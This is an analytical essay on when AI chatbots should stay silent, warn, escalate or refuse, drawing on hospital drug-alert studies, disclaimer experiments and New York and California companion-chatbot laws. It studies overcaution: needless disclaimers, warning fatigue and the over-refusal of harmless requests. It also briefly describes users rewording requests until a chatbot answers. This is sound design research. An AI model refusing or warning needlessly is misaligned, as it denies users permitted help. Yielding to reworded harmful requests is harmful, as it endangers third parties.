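A disclaimer on every answer also doesn't help the user identify which answers to doubt. In the terms used for drug alerts, it flags every harmful answer but has a specificity of zero, so its positive predictive value equals the base rate. If 5 in 100 answers contain a harmful mistake, 95 of the 100 disclaimers are unnecessary. If the model instead adds a disclaimer to only 20 answers, including four of the five harmful ones, one disclaimer in five is justified, but one harmful answer has no disclaimer.

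The second approach works only if the model can tell which of its answers are risky. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between how often its answers to a case were potentially harmful and how often they carried a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues found that models were more likely to add a disclaimer to an answer about an image when the image showed signs of serious disease. This result is more promising, but it links disclaimers to the danger to the patient, not to the chance that the model is wrong.

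### Do disclaimers change what people do?

The best experiment here is in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), which recruited 400 people online. Each answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was deliberately wrong. One group of about 100 saw the advice alone, and another saw it with a fixed reminder to verify the information.

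The table shows the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| | Advice alone | Advice with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 66% | 71% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 56% | 44% |

The ratio of these two rates rose from 1.17 to 1.62, a statistically significant increase (P = 0.04). The disclaimer therefore seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad, rather than simply making them more suspicious. It did better on this measure than two more elaborate designs, one that highlighted uncertain words and one that left out the final answer.

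But the result is fragile, because the P value is only just below the usual threshold and Bo and colleagues made many comparisons. The disclaimer did not significantly improve participants' final scores. In the bean task, participants who saw it moved less towards the advice overall, but did not become significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

The advice was also wrong far more often than most chatbot answers are. If 1,000 pieces of advice conflicted with users' own views and half were wrong, a fall of 12 percentage points in how often people followed such advice would stop them following bad advice 60 times. If only 5% were wrong, the same fall would do so six times. The effect might also shrink, because users would learn that the warning rarely mattered.

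*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found that the position and prominence of a disclaimer made no significant difference to how much its 52 participants said it influenced them. These self-reports seem unreliable, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.23 to 3.40 reported by those who saw one. A few participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the answer more. That could matter if it is common, but this study can't show how common it is.

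Warnings tied to a specific answer might work better than a fixed disclaimer. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool in which a second language model checks each chatbot answer and flags problems such as overconfidence or claims that may be invented. In the first week, 45 regular chatbot users worked as usual while the tool recorded its flags without showing them. In the second week, they could see the flags.

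Afterwards, 44 of the 45 said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. Their behaviour changed much less. They questioned, checked or corrected the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged answers in the first week and 10.8% in the second, not a statistically significant difference. They also reported looking for other viewpoints less often while the flags were visible. Some seem to have left the checking to the tool, and one felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". A standing disclaimer avoids this problem because it never implies that an answer is safe.

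The tool flagged 44% of answers in the second week, so it may have been too sensitive to hold people's attention. The study had no separate control group, and many participants earned a bonus for rating the flags, but their ratings are still useful for comparing types of warning. Participants found 80% of flags about relying on the chatbot for health or legal matters helpful, compared with only 42% of flags about the chatbot presenting itself as human.

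### Repetition and recovery

Bo and colleagues' four questions and a week of visible flags are both too short a test to show how people respond to a disclaimer after months. Bo and colleagues expected their disclaimer's effect to fade, and suggested varying the text or showing it only where errors are common.

Research on computer security warnings gives some support for this. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), a review, describes brain activity measurements in which attention to a warning had dropped by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition. Attention recovered after a period without the warning, and changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline. People who get used to ignoring warnings in one program may ignore similar ones elsewhere.

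If chatbot disclaimers work the same way, users' attention would fade fastest with a notice on every answer and would have some time to recover between daily notices. Even a user who reads a disclaimer carefully may still have no practical way to check the answer.

### Reminder laws in New York and California

People use companion chatbots for conversation and emotional support, and lawmakers worry less about wrong answers from them than about users becoming attached to a machine. New York's rule took effect on November 5, 2025 and California's SB 243 on January 1, 2026, according to LexBlog. The table draws on New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), LegiScan's *CA SB243*, and an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

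| | New York | California, SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets regular reminders | Every user | Users the company knows are minors |
| When | At the start of an interaction, though not necessarily more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues | At least every three hours if the interaction continues |
| Message | The user is not communicating with a human | The chatbot is not human, and the user should take a break |
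| Other notices | None in this rule | Known minors must learn that they are using AI, and anyone must be told if a reasonable person would be misled |

An adult who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening would see a reminder every day in New York. In California, the same adult might never see one if the app is obviously a chatbot. An earlier version of the California bill, described in July 2025 by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required reminders for every user at the start of a conversation and every three hours, much like New York's law. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue under the law (Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*).

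California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The law amends the section of state code that contains the reminder rule (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) reports that the law imposes time limits on minors' chatbot use and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. A time limit enforces the break that a reminder only suggests, so California has in effect added a hard stop to a passive alert.

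The new law also addresses a gap in SB 243, whose reminders protect only users the company knows are minors. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), companies must now either determine every user's age or apply the law's protections for minors to all users, adults included.

### Can a reminder do harm?

The New York legislator Alex Bores argued in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people who know a companion is software may still come to respond to it as they would to a person. He said that interrupting them regularly with a reminder could stop some of them from becoming emotionally attached.

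The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo disagree. In a February 2026 opinion paper, they argue that reminders are unlikely to do much for people who chose a chatbot because they wanted to talk to one (UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*). Reminders could also hurt isolated users. The Independent explains that someone already upset would be told, perhaps while confiding, that the listener is fundamentally different from them. WUWM (2026) also reports a concern that people may disclose more when they remember the listener is a machine, although these conversations lack the legal protection of a talk with a doctor or lawyer.

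Both sides accept that most users already know they are talking to software. They disagree about how interruptions affect these users, and neither has direct evidence that they help or harm. In an exploratory study by Folk and Dunn, people who felt emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for social purposes, and greater use predicted more isolation four months later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. If the chatbots caused that isolation, interrupting long conversations could help. But the people who talk longest, and so see the most timed reminders, may also be the most isolated and the most easily hurt.

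Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, who do not reject all reminders, want research on how to word them, when to send or pause them, and how they affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026). A fixed timer sends the same reminder after three hours of a fantasy game as after three hours of talk about a bereavement.

California's message would be useful to test because it combines a reminder that the chatbot is not human, which most users already know and which calls for no action, with a suggestion to take a break. Researchers could randomly assign users to either message, both or neither, then compare their distress, their time with the chatbot and their contact with other people over several months. If the suggestion to take a break worked as well alone, lawmakers could drop the "not human" reminder, which Laestadius and Campos-Castillo consider the part most likely to hurt users.

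## Choosing between silence, a warning, escalation and refusal

Reminders, refusals, drug alerts and permission prompts can all prevent harm, but they also burden the user. Whether one is worth using depends partly on who receives it, who would suffer without it, and how often it is right. The table compares the five hospital cases with the five AI cases on these points.

| Case | Recipient | Person at risk | Can the user proceed? | Precision | Main measure |
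|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders and drug alerts, New York | Clinician | Patient | Yes | Unknown; about a quarter of reminders were repeats | Clicks to accept |
| Tiered drug alerts, Boston | Prescriber | Patient | Not in the top tier | Unknown; a committee ranked drug pairs by severity | Clicks to accept |
| Tailored drug alerts, Dutch intensive care | Doctor | Patient | Yes | Unknown; experts chose the relevant interactions | Risky combinations that patients received |
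| Prescribing block, Philadelphia | Prescriber | Patient | Only with an exception | Unknown; 4 of 52 patients had delayed treatment | Reordering within 10 minutes |
| Kidney alert, Connecticut and Rhode Island | Clinician | Patient | Yes | 99.8% of alerts correct | Worsening, dialysis or death |
| AI Consult, Kenya | Clinical officer | Patient | Yes | Treatment errors in 68% of visits left in red | Errors in notes; later, treatment failure |
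| Permission prompts, coding agents | Developer | Developer, employer or others | Yes, by approving | Low; most requests are harmless | Dangerous commands approved |
| Emergency and crisis messages | Member of the public | Usually the same person | Yes | 65% of answers too urgent when home care was enough | Advice in written test cases |
| Chatbot refusals | User | User or others | No, but other sources exist | Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless sensitive requests on Claude.ai | Answers to test prompts |
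| Disclaimers and reminders | User | Usually the same person | Yes | For a notice on every answer, the same as the error rate | How often models add them |

The precision figures measure different things, so they are no basis for ranking the cases. But accuracy alone does not make a warning useful. The kidney alert was almost always right, yet patients did no better overall. Only the kidney alert and AI Consult had trials whose main outcome was patients' health, and neither trial found a statistically significant benefit. A developer therefore has to estimate what a warning changes, as well as how often it is right, and compare the benefit with the burden the warning imposes.

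### When an interruption is worth its cost

The computer scientist Eric Horvitz worked on this comparison at Microsoft Research in the 1990s. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that estimated from an email how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar without asking. Acting and doing nothing have the same expected value at a threshold probability, p*:

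p* = cost of unwanted help ÷ (cost of unwanted help + benefit of wanted help)

If opening an unwanted calendar does the user 1 unit of harm and opening a wanted one provides 3 units of benefit, LookOut should open the calendar when the probability that the user wants it is above 25%. The threshold rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted window is then more disruptive. At intermediate probabilities, it is usually best to ask whether the user wants the calendar, since a needless question is less annoying than a needless calendar.

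*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; written in 1999 and put online in 2013) applies similar reasoning to email alerts. An alert is valuable only to the extent that it gets the user to read a message sooner. Suppose a message loses 2 units of value a minute and the user would otherwise read it in 30 minutes. An alert that gets the user to read it immediately is then worth 60 units. Suppose also that an interruption loses 80 units if the user is writing and 10 if the user is browsing. When each is equally likely, the expected loss is 45 units, which is less than 60, so the alert is worthwhile. When the user is 90% likely to be writing, the expected loss is 73 units and the software should wait.

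Horvitz and colleagues also propose grouping several messages into one alert, which can distract the user less than separate alerts. The batched drug alerts in Boston suggest that this has a limit, because a serious warning is easy to miss among minor ones.

These formulas include the distraction at the moment of the alert. The hospital evidence suggests that a needless warning can also have a later cost, by weakening people's response to the next one. Adding that cost gives a simple rule for warnings:

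Warn when p × H × r > c + a

Here *p* is the chance of harm if the system stays silent, *H* is the size of the harm, and *r* is the chance that the warning prevents it. The cost of the interruption is *c*, and *a* is the loss from weaker responses to later warnings. Dividing both sides by H × r gives the threshold:

p > (c + a) ÷ (H × r)

Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing 1,000 minutes of the user's time, about one waking day. The warning prevents it 20% of the time, and *c* and *a* are one minute each. The threshold is then 2 ÷ 200, or 1%. If users start to ignore the warning and *r* falls by half, the threshold doubles to 2%. The developer should then show the warning less often or make it more convincing, because repeating it would take more of the user's time for less benefit.

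The value of *r* has to be the difference the warning makes. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant or concerned a risk that clinicians were already managing, so reading them carefully would not have changed the patient's care.

Acting on a warning can also do harm. In the studies that Chen and colleagues pooled, kidney alerts were associated with more dialysis and more specialist consultations but not with fewer deaths. Sometimes the advice is wrong. The most common faults in the harmful advice that reviewers found in the earlier version of AI Consult were inappropriate medications (46.2%) and omitting a critical possible diagnosis (31.6%), according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026). A developer should subtract such harm from the benefit,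 which could make *r* negative.

### What one drug alert is worth

Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009) roughly estimated how often a drug alert prevents an injury. They studied 279,476 outpatient prescriptions that triggered alerts in Massachusetts in the first half of 2006. An expert panel estimated how likely common drug interactions were to injure patients, and how badly. From these estimates, the researchers calculated that alerts had probably prevented 402 injuries, 49 of them potentially serious, and that it took 331 alerts to prevent one. The 331 seems to refer to a narrower group of alerts, since 279,476 divided by 402 is about 695.

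At one prevented injury per 331 alerts, p × r is about 0.3%. The alerts saved an estimated $402,619 in medical care, or about $1,000 per prevented injury, so the average alert saved about $3. If a clinician's time costs $2 a minute, the average alert saves more than it costs as long as it takes less than 90 seconds.

The average conceals a large difference between alerts. About 10% of them accounted for 60% of the prevented injuries and 78% of the savings, which implies the following:

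| | Alerts per injury prevented | Medical costs saved per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Most valuable 10% | 55 | $24 |
| Other 90% | 745 | $0.74 |

Weingart and colleagues conclude that prescribing systems should suppress low-value alerts. The interruption alone is a weak reason to do so, because 74 cents pays for about 22 seconds of a clinician's time and a clinician can often dismiss an alert faster than that. Preventing an injury is also worth more to the patient than the cost of treating it. The case for suppression therefore depends mainly on *a*, which here is how much low-value alerts weaken responses to valuable ones.

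The panel's estimates were very uncertain. The interquartile range for prevented injuries was 133 to 846, or about 1,000 to 160 alerts per injury prevented.

### The cost to later warnings

To illustrate how large *a* could be, suppose a user heeds a single warning 30% of the time, and each extra warning in the same session cuts that rate by 30%.

| Warnings shown | Chance of heeding each one | Expected number heeded |
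|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 14.7% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 10.3% | 0.41 |

The user has a 14.7% chance of heeding the third warning, but adding it reduces the expected number heeded among the other two from 0.42 to 0.29, so the expected total rises by only 0.02. A fourth warning does more harm than good, even if it is as accurate and important as the others.

When warnings differ in importance, adding a minor one can do harm much sooner. Each extra warning reduces the effect of the existing ones by 30%, and the new warning also works at only 70% of the old rate. It is worth adding only if its value (p × H) is more than 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 43%, of the combined value of the existing warnings. If one danger is ten times as important as another, the user is better off seeing only the warning about the greater danger.

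The 30% reduction comes from the New York study by Ancker and colleagues. It is a correlation across clinicians, so adding a reminder might not have the same effect on any one of them. The estimate is also imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from 18% to 40%, and the best number of equally important warnings would be five at the low end and two at the high end. A developer would need to measure the effect among its own users before setting a limit.

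### Adding escalation and refusal

Escalation takes up the time of a human who can handle only so many cases, and it often makes the user wait. Refusal takes away a benefit from legitimate users. If silence has a value of zero, the other choices are worth:

- Warning: p × H × r − (c + a)
- Escalation: p × H × e − w
- Refusal: p × H × s − (1 − p) × L

Here *e* is the chance that escalation prevents the harm, *s* is the chance that refusal does, *w* is the combined burden of the human's time and the user's wait, and *L* is the benefit a legitimate user loses. The best choice is the one with the highest value. Refusal is better than silence when p > L ÷ (H × s + L), which has the same form as Horvitz's threshold.

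Suppose an online pharmacy's chatbot takes orders for a painkiller that reacts badly with some other medicines. A reaction would be as bad for the customer as losing 1,000 minutes. The chatbot can complete the order without comment, add a warning, hold the order until a pharmacist has checked it, or refuse. As before, a warning prevents 20% of reactions and takes two minutes. A pharmacist's check prevents 80% and takes 20 minutes, including the wait. A refusal prevents only 90%, because some customers buy the drug elsewhere, and a customer who could have taken the drug safely loses 100 minutes. The table gives the value of each choice in minutes, using these invented figures.

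| Chance of a reaction | Silence | Warning | Escalation | Refusal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | −1 | −16 | −95 | Silence |
| 2% | 0 | 2 | −4 | −80 | Warning |
| 10% | 0 | 18 | 60 | 0 | Escalation |
| 60% | 0 | 118 | 460 | 500 | Refusal |

The best choice changes from silence to a warning at 1%, to escalation at 3%, and to refusal at 40%. The threshold for refusal is high because the pharmacist can stop most dangerous orders while letting safe ones through. Without a pharmacist, the chatbot should start refusing at about 12%. Offering a safer painkiller would lower *L*, much as a partial answer does when a chatbot would otherwise refuse.

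Asking a question may be better still. Suppose 100 of 1,000 orders would cause a reaction, a 10% risk. The chatbot asks each customer whether they take a blood thinner, which takes a minute. If 300 say yes, including 96 of those who would have a reaction, the pharmacist needs to check only those 300 orders, because the risk among the other 700 is below 1%. The total value rises from 60,000 minutes to 69,800, and the pharmacist does less than a third of the work.

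Escalation becomes harder to ration when the possible harm is severe. If the reaction were a serious bleed, 50 times as bad, then under the formulas the system would send every order with a risk between 0.06% and about 1.6% to the pharmacist and refuse riskier ones. That could easily be more orders than one person can check. The pharmacist should then check the orders where a check adds the most value over the next-best choice. Here, those are the orders with a risk of about 0.3%, because a warning is about as good as a check when the risk is near 0.06%, and a refusal is about as good when it is near 1.6%.

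Hospital pharmacists face the same limit. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so each accepted change took about 40 reviews. Staged review, as in Claude Code's auto mode, can save human time by having software clear the easy cases first.

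### Where the hospital comparison breaks down

A chatbot's user, unlike most clinicians, may intend harm, which a warning will not prevent. A developer therefore has to estimate a separate *p* for accidents and for deliberate misuse. If a question about pesticides carries a 2% chance of an accident and a 0.1% chance of a deliberate poisoning, only the 2% counts in favour of a warning. Changing a hospital's alerts does not make a drug pair more dangerous, but malicious users may reword their requests until a chatbot answers, so a *p* estimated from past requests can quickly become out of date.

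A hospital record contains the patient's test results, whereas a chatbot often has only the user's word. A user's claim is reassuring only if honest users are more likely to make it than dishonest ones. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to open a certain lock. Ten are burglars, and 300 are locksmiths who mention their job. If five of the burglars also claim to be locksmiths, burglars make up 5 of the 305 people making that claim, or 1.6%, compared with 1% of everyone who asked. If the chatbot required proof and only one burglar could fake it, the share would fall to 0.3%.

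Lay users may also leave out facts that would show they are in danger. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* points out that medical tests for language models usually supply complete histories prepared by experts, while a real patient may be frightened and barely able to describe the problem. Lay users can also do less with a warning. A doctor who reads that two drugs interact can order a blood test, but a patient might just stop taking one, which could be worse. A warning to a patient therefore needs to include a safe next step.

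A drug alert responds to a decision someone else made, but a chatbot often gives both the advice and the warning. If its advice may be wrong, the chatbot can often help more by improving it or asking for a missing fact than by adding a disclaimer.

Some harms fall on people outside the conversation. A bad prescription also puts someone other than the clinician at risk, but the clinician has a professional duty to the patient and could face a lawsuit. A chatbot user may have no such reason to protect a stranger. Consent matters too, since an adult can accept the risks of a dangerous sport for themselves but not for a neighbour. The formula treats harm to the user and harm to others alike, so a developer may reasonably give extra weight to harm to others.

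Hospitals can check whether a patient bled after an override, but a chatbot's developer rarely learns whether a user went to the emergency department. Someone who leaves the conversation may have followed the advice or given up on it. Ordinary chat logs therefore contain little information about *H* or *r*.

The choice is hardest for rare catastrophes. Suppose a refusal delays a legitimate user by 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of preventing a harm equivalent to losing a billion minutes, or about 25 human lifetimes. Refusing is then worthwhile if more than one request in 50 million would lead to the harm. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, a developer would need to follow up about 150 million requests and find no such harm. That isn't realistic, so the decision has to depend on expert judgement about what the information would enable.

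### The case for fixed rules

Developers mostly lack the numbers to put into these formulas. The expert estimates behind the 331 figure varied widely, and within a given case ChatGPT Health's answers were no more likely to be right when its confidence score was higher. A formula can also make an arbitrary choice look scientific. A company could raise its estimate of *H* until every answer carried a warning if it feared lawsuits, or lower the estimate if it wanted fewer interruptions.

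A fixed rule avoids some of these problems. Users can learn what a chatbot will refuse, auditors can check whether it followed the rule, and a persuasive user cannot talk it into a lower estimate of the risk. But a fixed rule can be badly wrong for a particular person. The Philadelphia block was wrong for the four patients whose treatment it delayed, even though it was narrow. According to Penn Medicine, only 342 of about 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs generated an alert.

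Fixed rules don't avoid the trade-off either. Horvitz notes that designers or users can set thresholds directly, but that any threshold implies a judgement about benefits and drawbacks. For example, if a hospital shows alerts that prevent one injury per 745, and each alert takes a minute of a clinician's time, the hospital is in effect treating an injury as at least as bad as losing 745 minutes, or about 12 hours, of that time. That is clearly reasonable for a serious bleed but doubtful for a mild rash.

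Rough estimates are also often good enough. In the pharmacy example, an order with an estimated risk of 10% should go to the pharmacist even if the true risk is anywhere from 3% to 40%. A developer can vary each number in this way and focus its research on those that would change the decision.

Fixed rules seem best suited to extreme harms, especially when users may be hostile and the developer cannot observe what happens. The formulas are more useful for common, moderate risks, because a developer can test whether a different threshold works better. The old Boston system used both approaches. It had hard stops for a very short list of drug pairs and gave clinicians more discretion over the rest.

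### What to log and test

A developer can use logs and experiments to replace some of the guesses with measurements.

| Quantity | What to log | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (*p*) | All cases checked, including those with no intervention | Expert review of random samples at each estimated level of risk |
| Size of harm (*H*) | Reported injuries and losses | Follow-up with users who agree to it |
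| Effect of a warning (*r*) | What the user did next | Random assignment to a warning or silence, for minor risks |
| Cost of interruption (*c*) | Time spent on the message and tasks abandoned | Comparison of task times with and without it |
| Effect on later warnings (*a*) | How many warnings each user has already seen | Random assignment to more or fewer minor warnings |
| Cost of escalation (*w*) | Waiting times and cases per reviewer | Tests of how speed and accuracy change as the queue grows |
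| Benefit lost to refusal (*L*) | Refused requests, rewordings and appeals | Expert review and interviews with users |

The log of users' responses should cover more than acceptance. In a survey of outpatient clinicians by Weingart, Simchowitz and Shiman (2009), 63% said that in the previous month they had responded to an alert by doing something other than stopping or changing the prescription. More clinicians complained about alerts for drugs the patient no longer took (58%) than about the number of alerts (37%), which points to a possible improvement that alert counts might not have revealed.

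Before showing a new warning, a developer can run it silently to see how often it would appear. In the kidney alert trial, Wilson and colleagues logged 226,316 alerts for 6,030 patients, including silent ones. Each patient had about 38 alerts on average, because several clinicians treated each patient and the alert could reappear when one of them reopened the chart.

The choice of reviewers can change the results. Korom and colleagues describe an early audit in which Penda's own staff checked 100 visits that used AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. Outside researchers later found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of responses from the same version. If that were the true rate, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two reviews probably used different standards. Language models can review far more cases than people can, but may judge them differently. The automatic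 version of AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 22% according to GPT-4.1 and by 13% according to physicians.

Measuring *a* requires a different experiment from measuring *r*. Wilson and colleagues randomly assigned patients, so the same clinician could see an alert for one patient and none for the next. They enlarged the trial by 20% because clinicians might apply what they learned from alerts to patients in usual care. Fatigue would also carry over between patients and affect both groups. To detect it, a developer has to assign each user to receive either many minor warnings or few, then compare the two groups' responses to the same important warning. Detecting a fall in the response rate from 30% to 25% would take about 1,250 users in each group, assuming each sees one important warning. Everyone would still receive that warning, so the experiment would not need to hide a serious danger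 from anyone.

The developer should also decide in advance what evidence of harm would end the test, and check for harm in each group of users separately. The kidney trial's guidelines required less evidence to stop for harm (P ≤ 0.005) than for benefit (P ≤ 0.001), but the safety board's analyses combined all six hospitals. For a chatbot, these groups would include minors, people in distress, and people who use it in languages with little training data.
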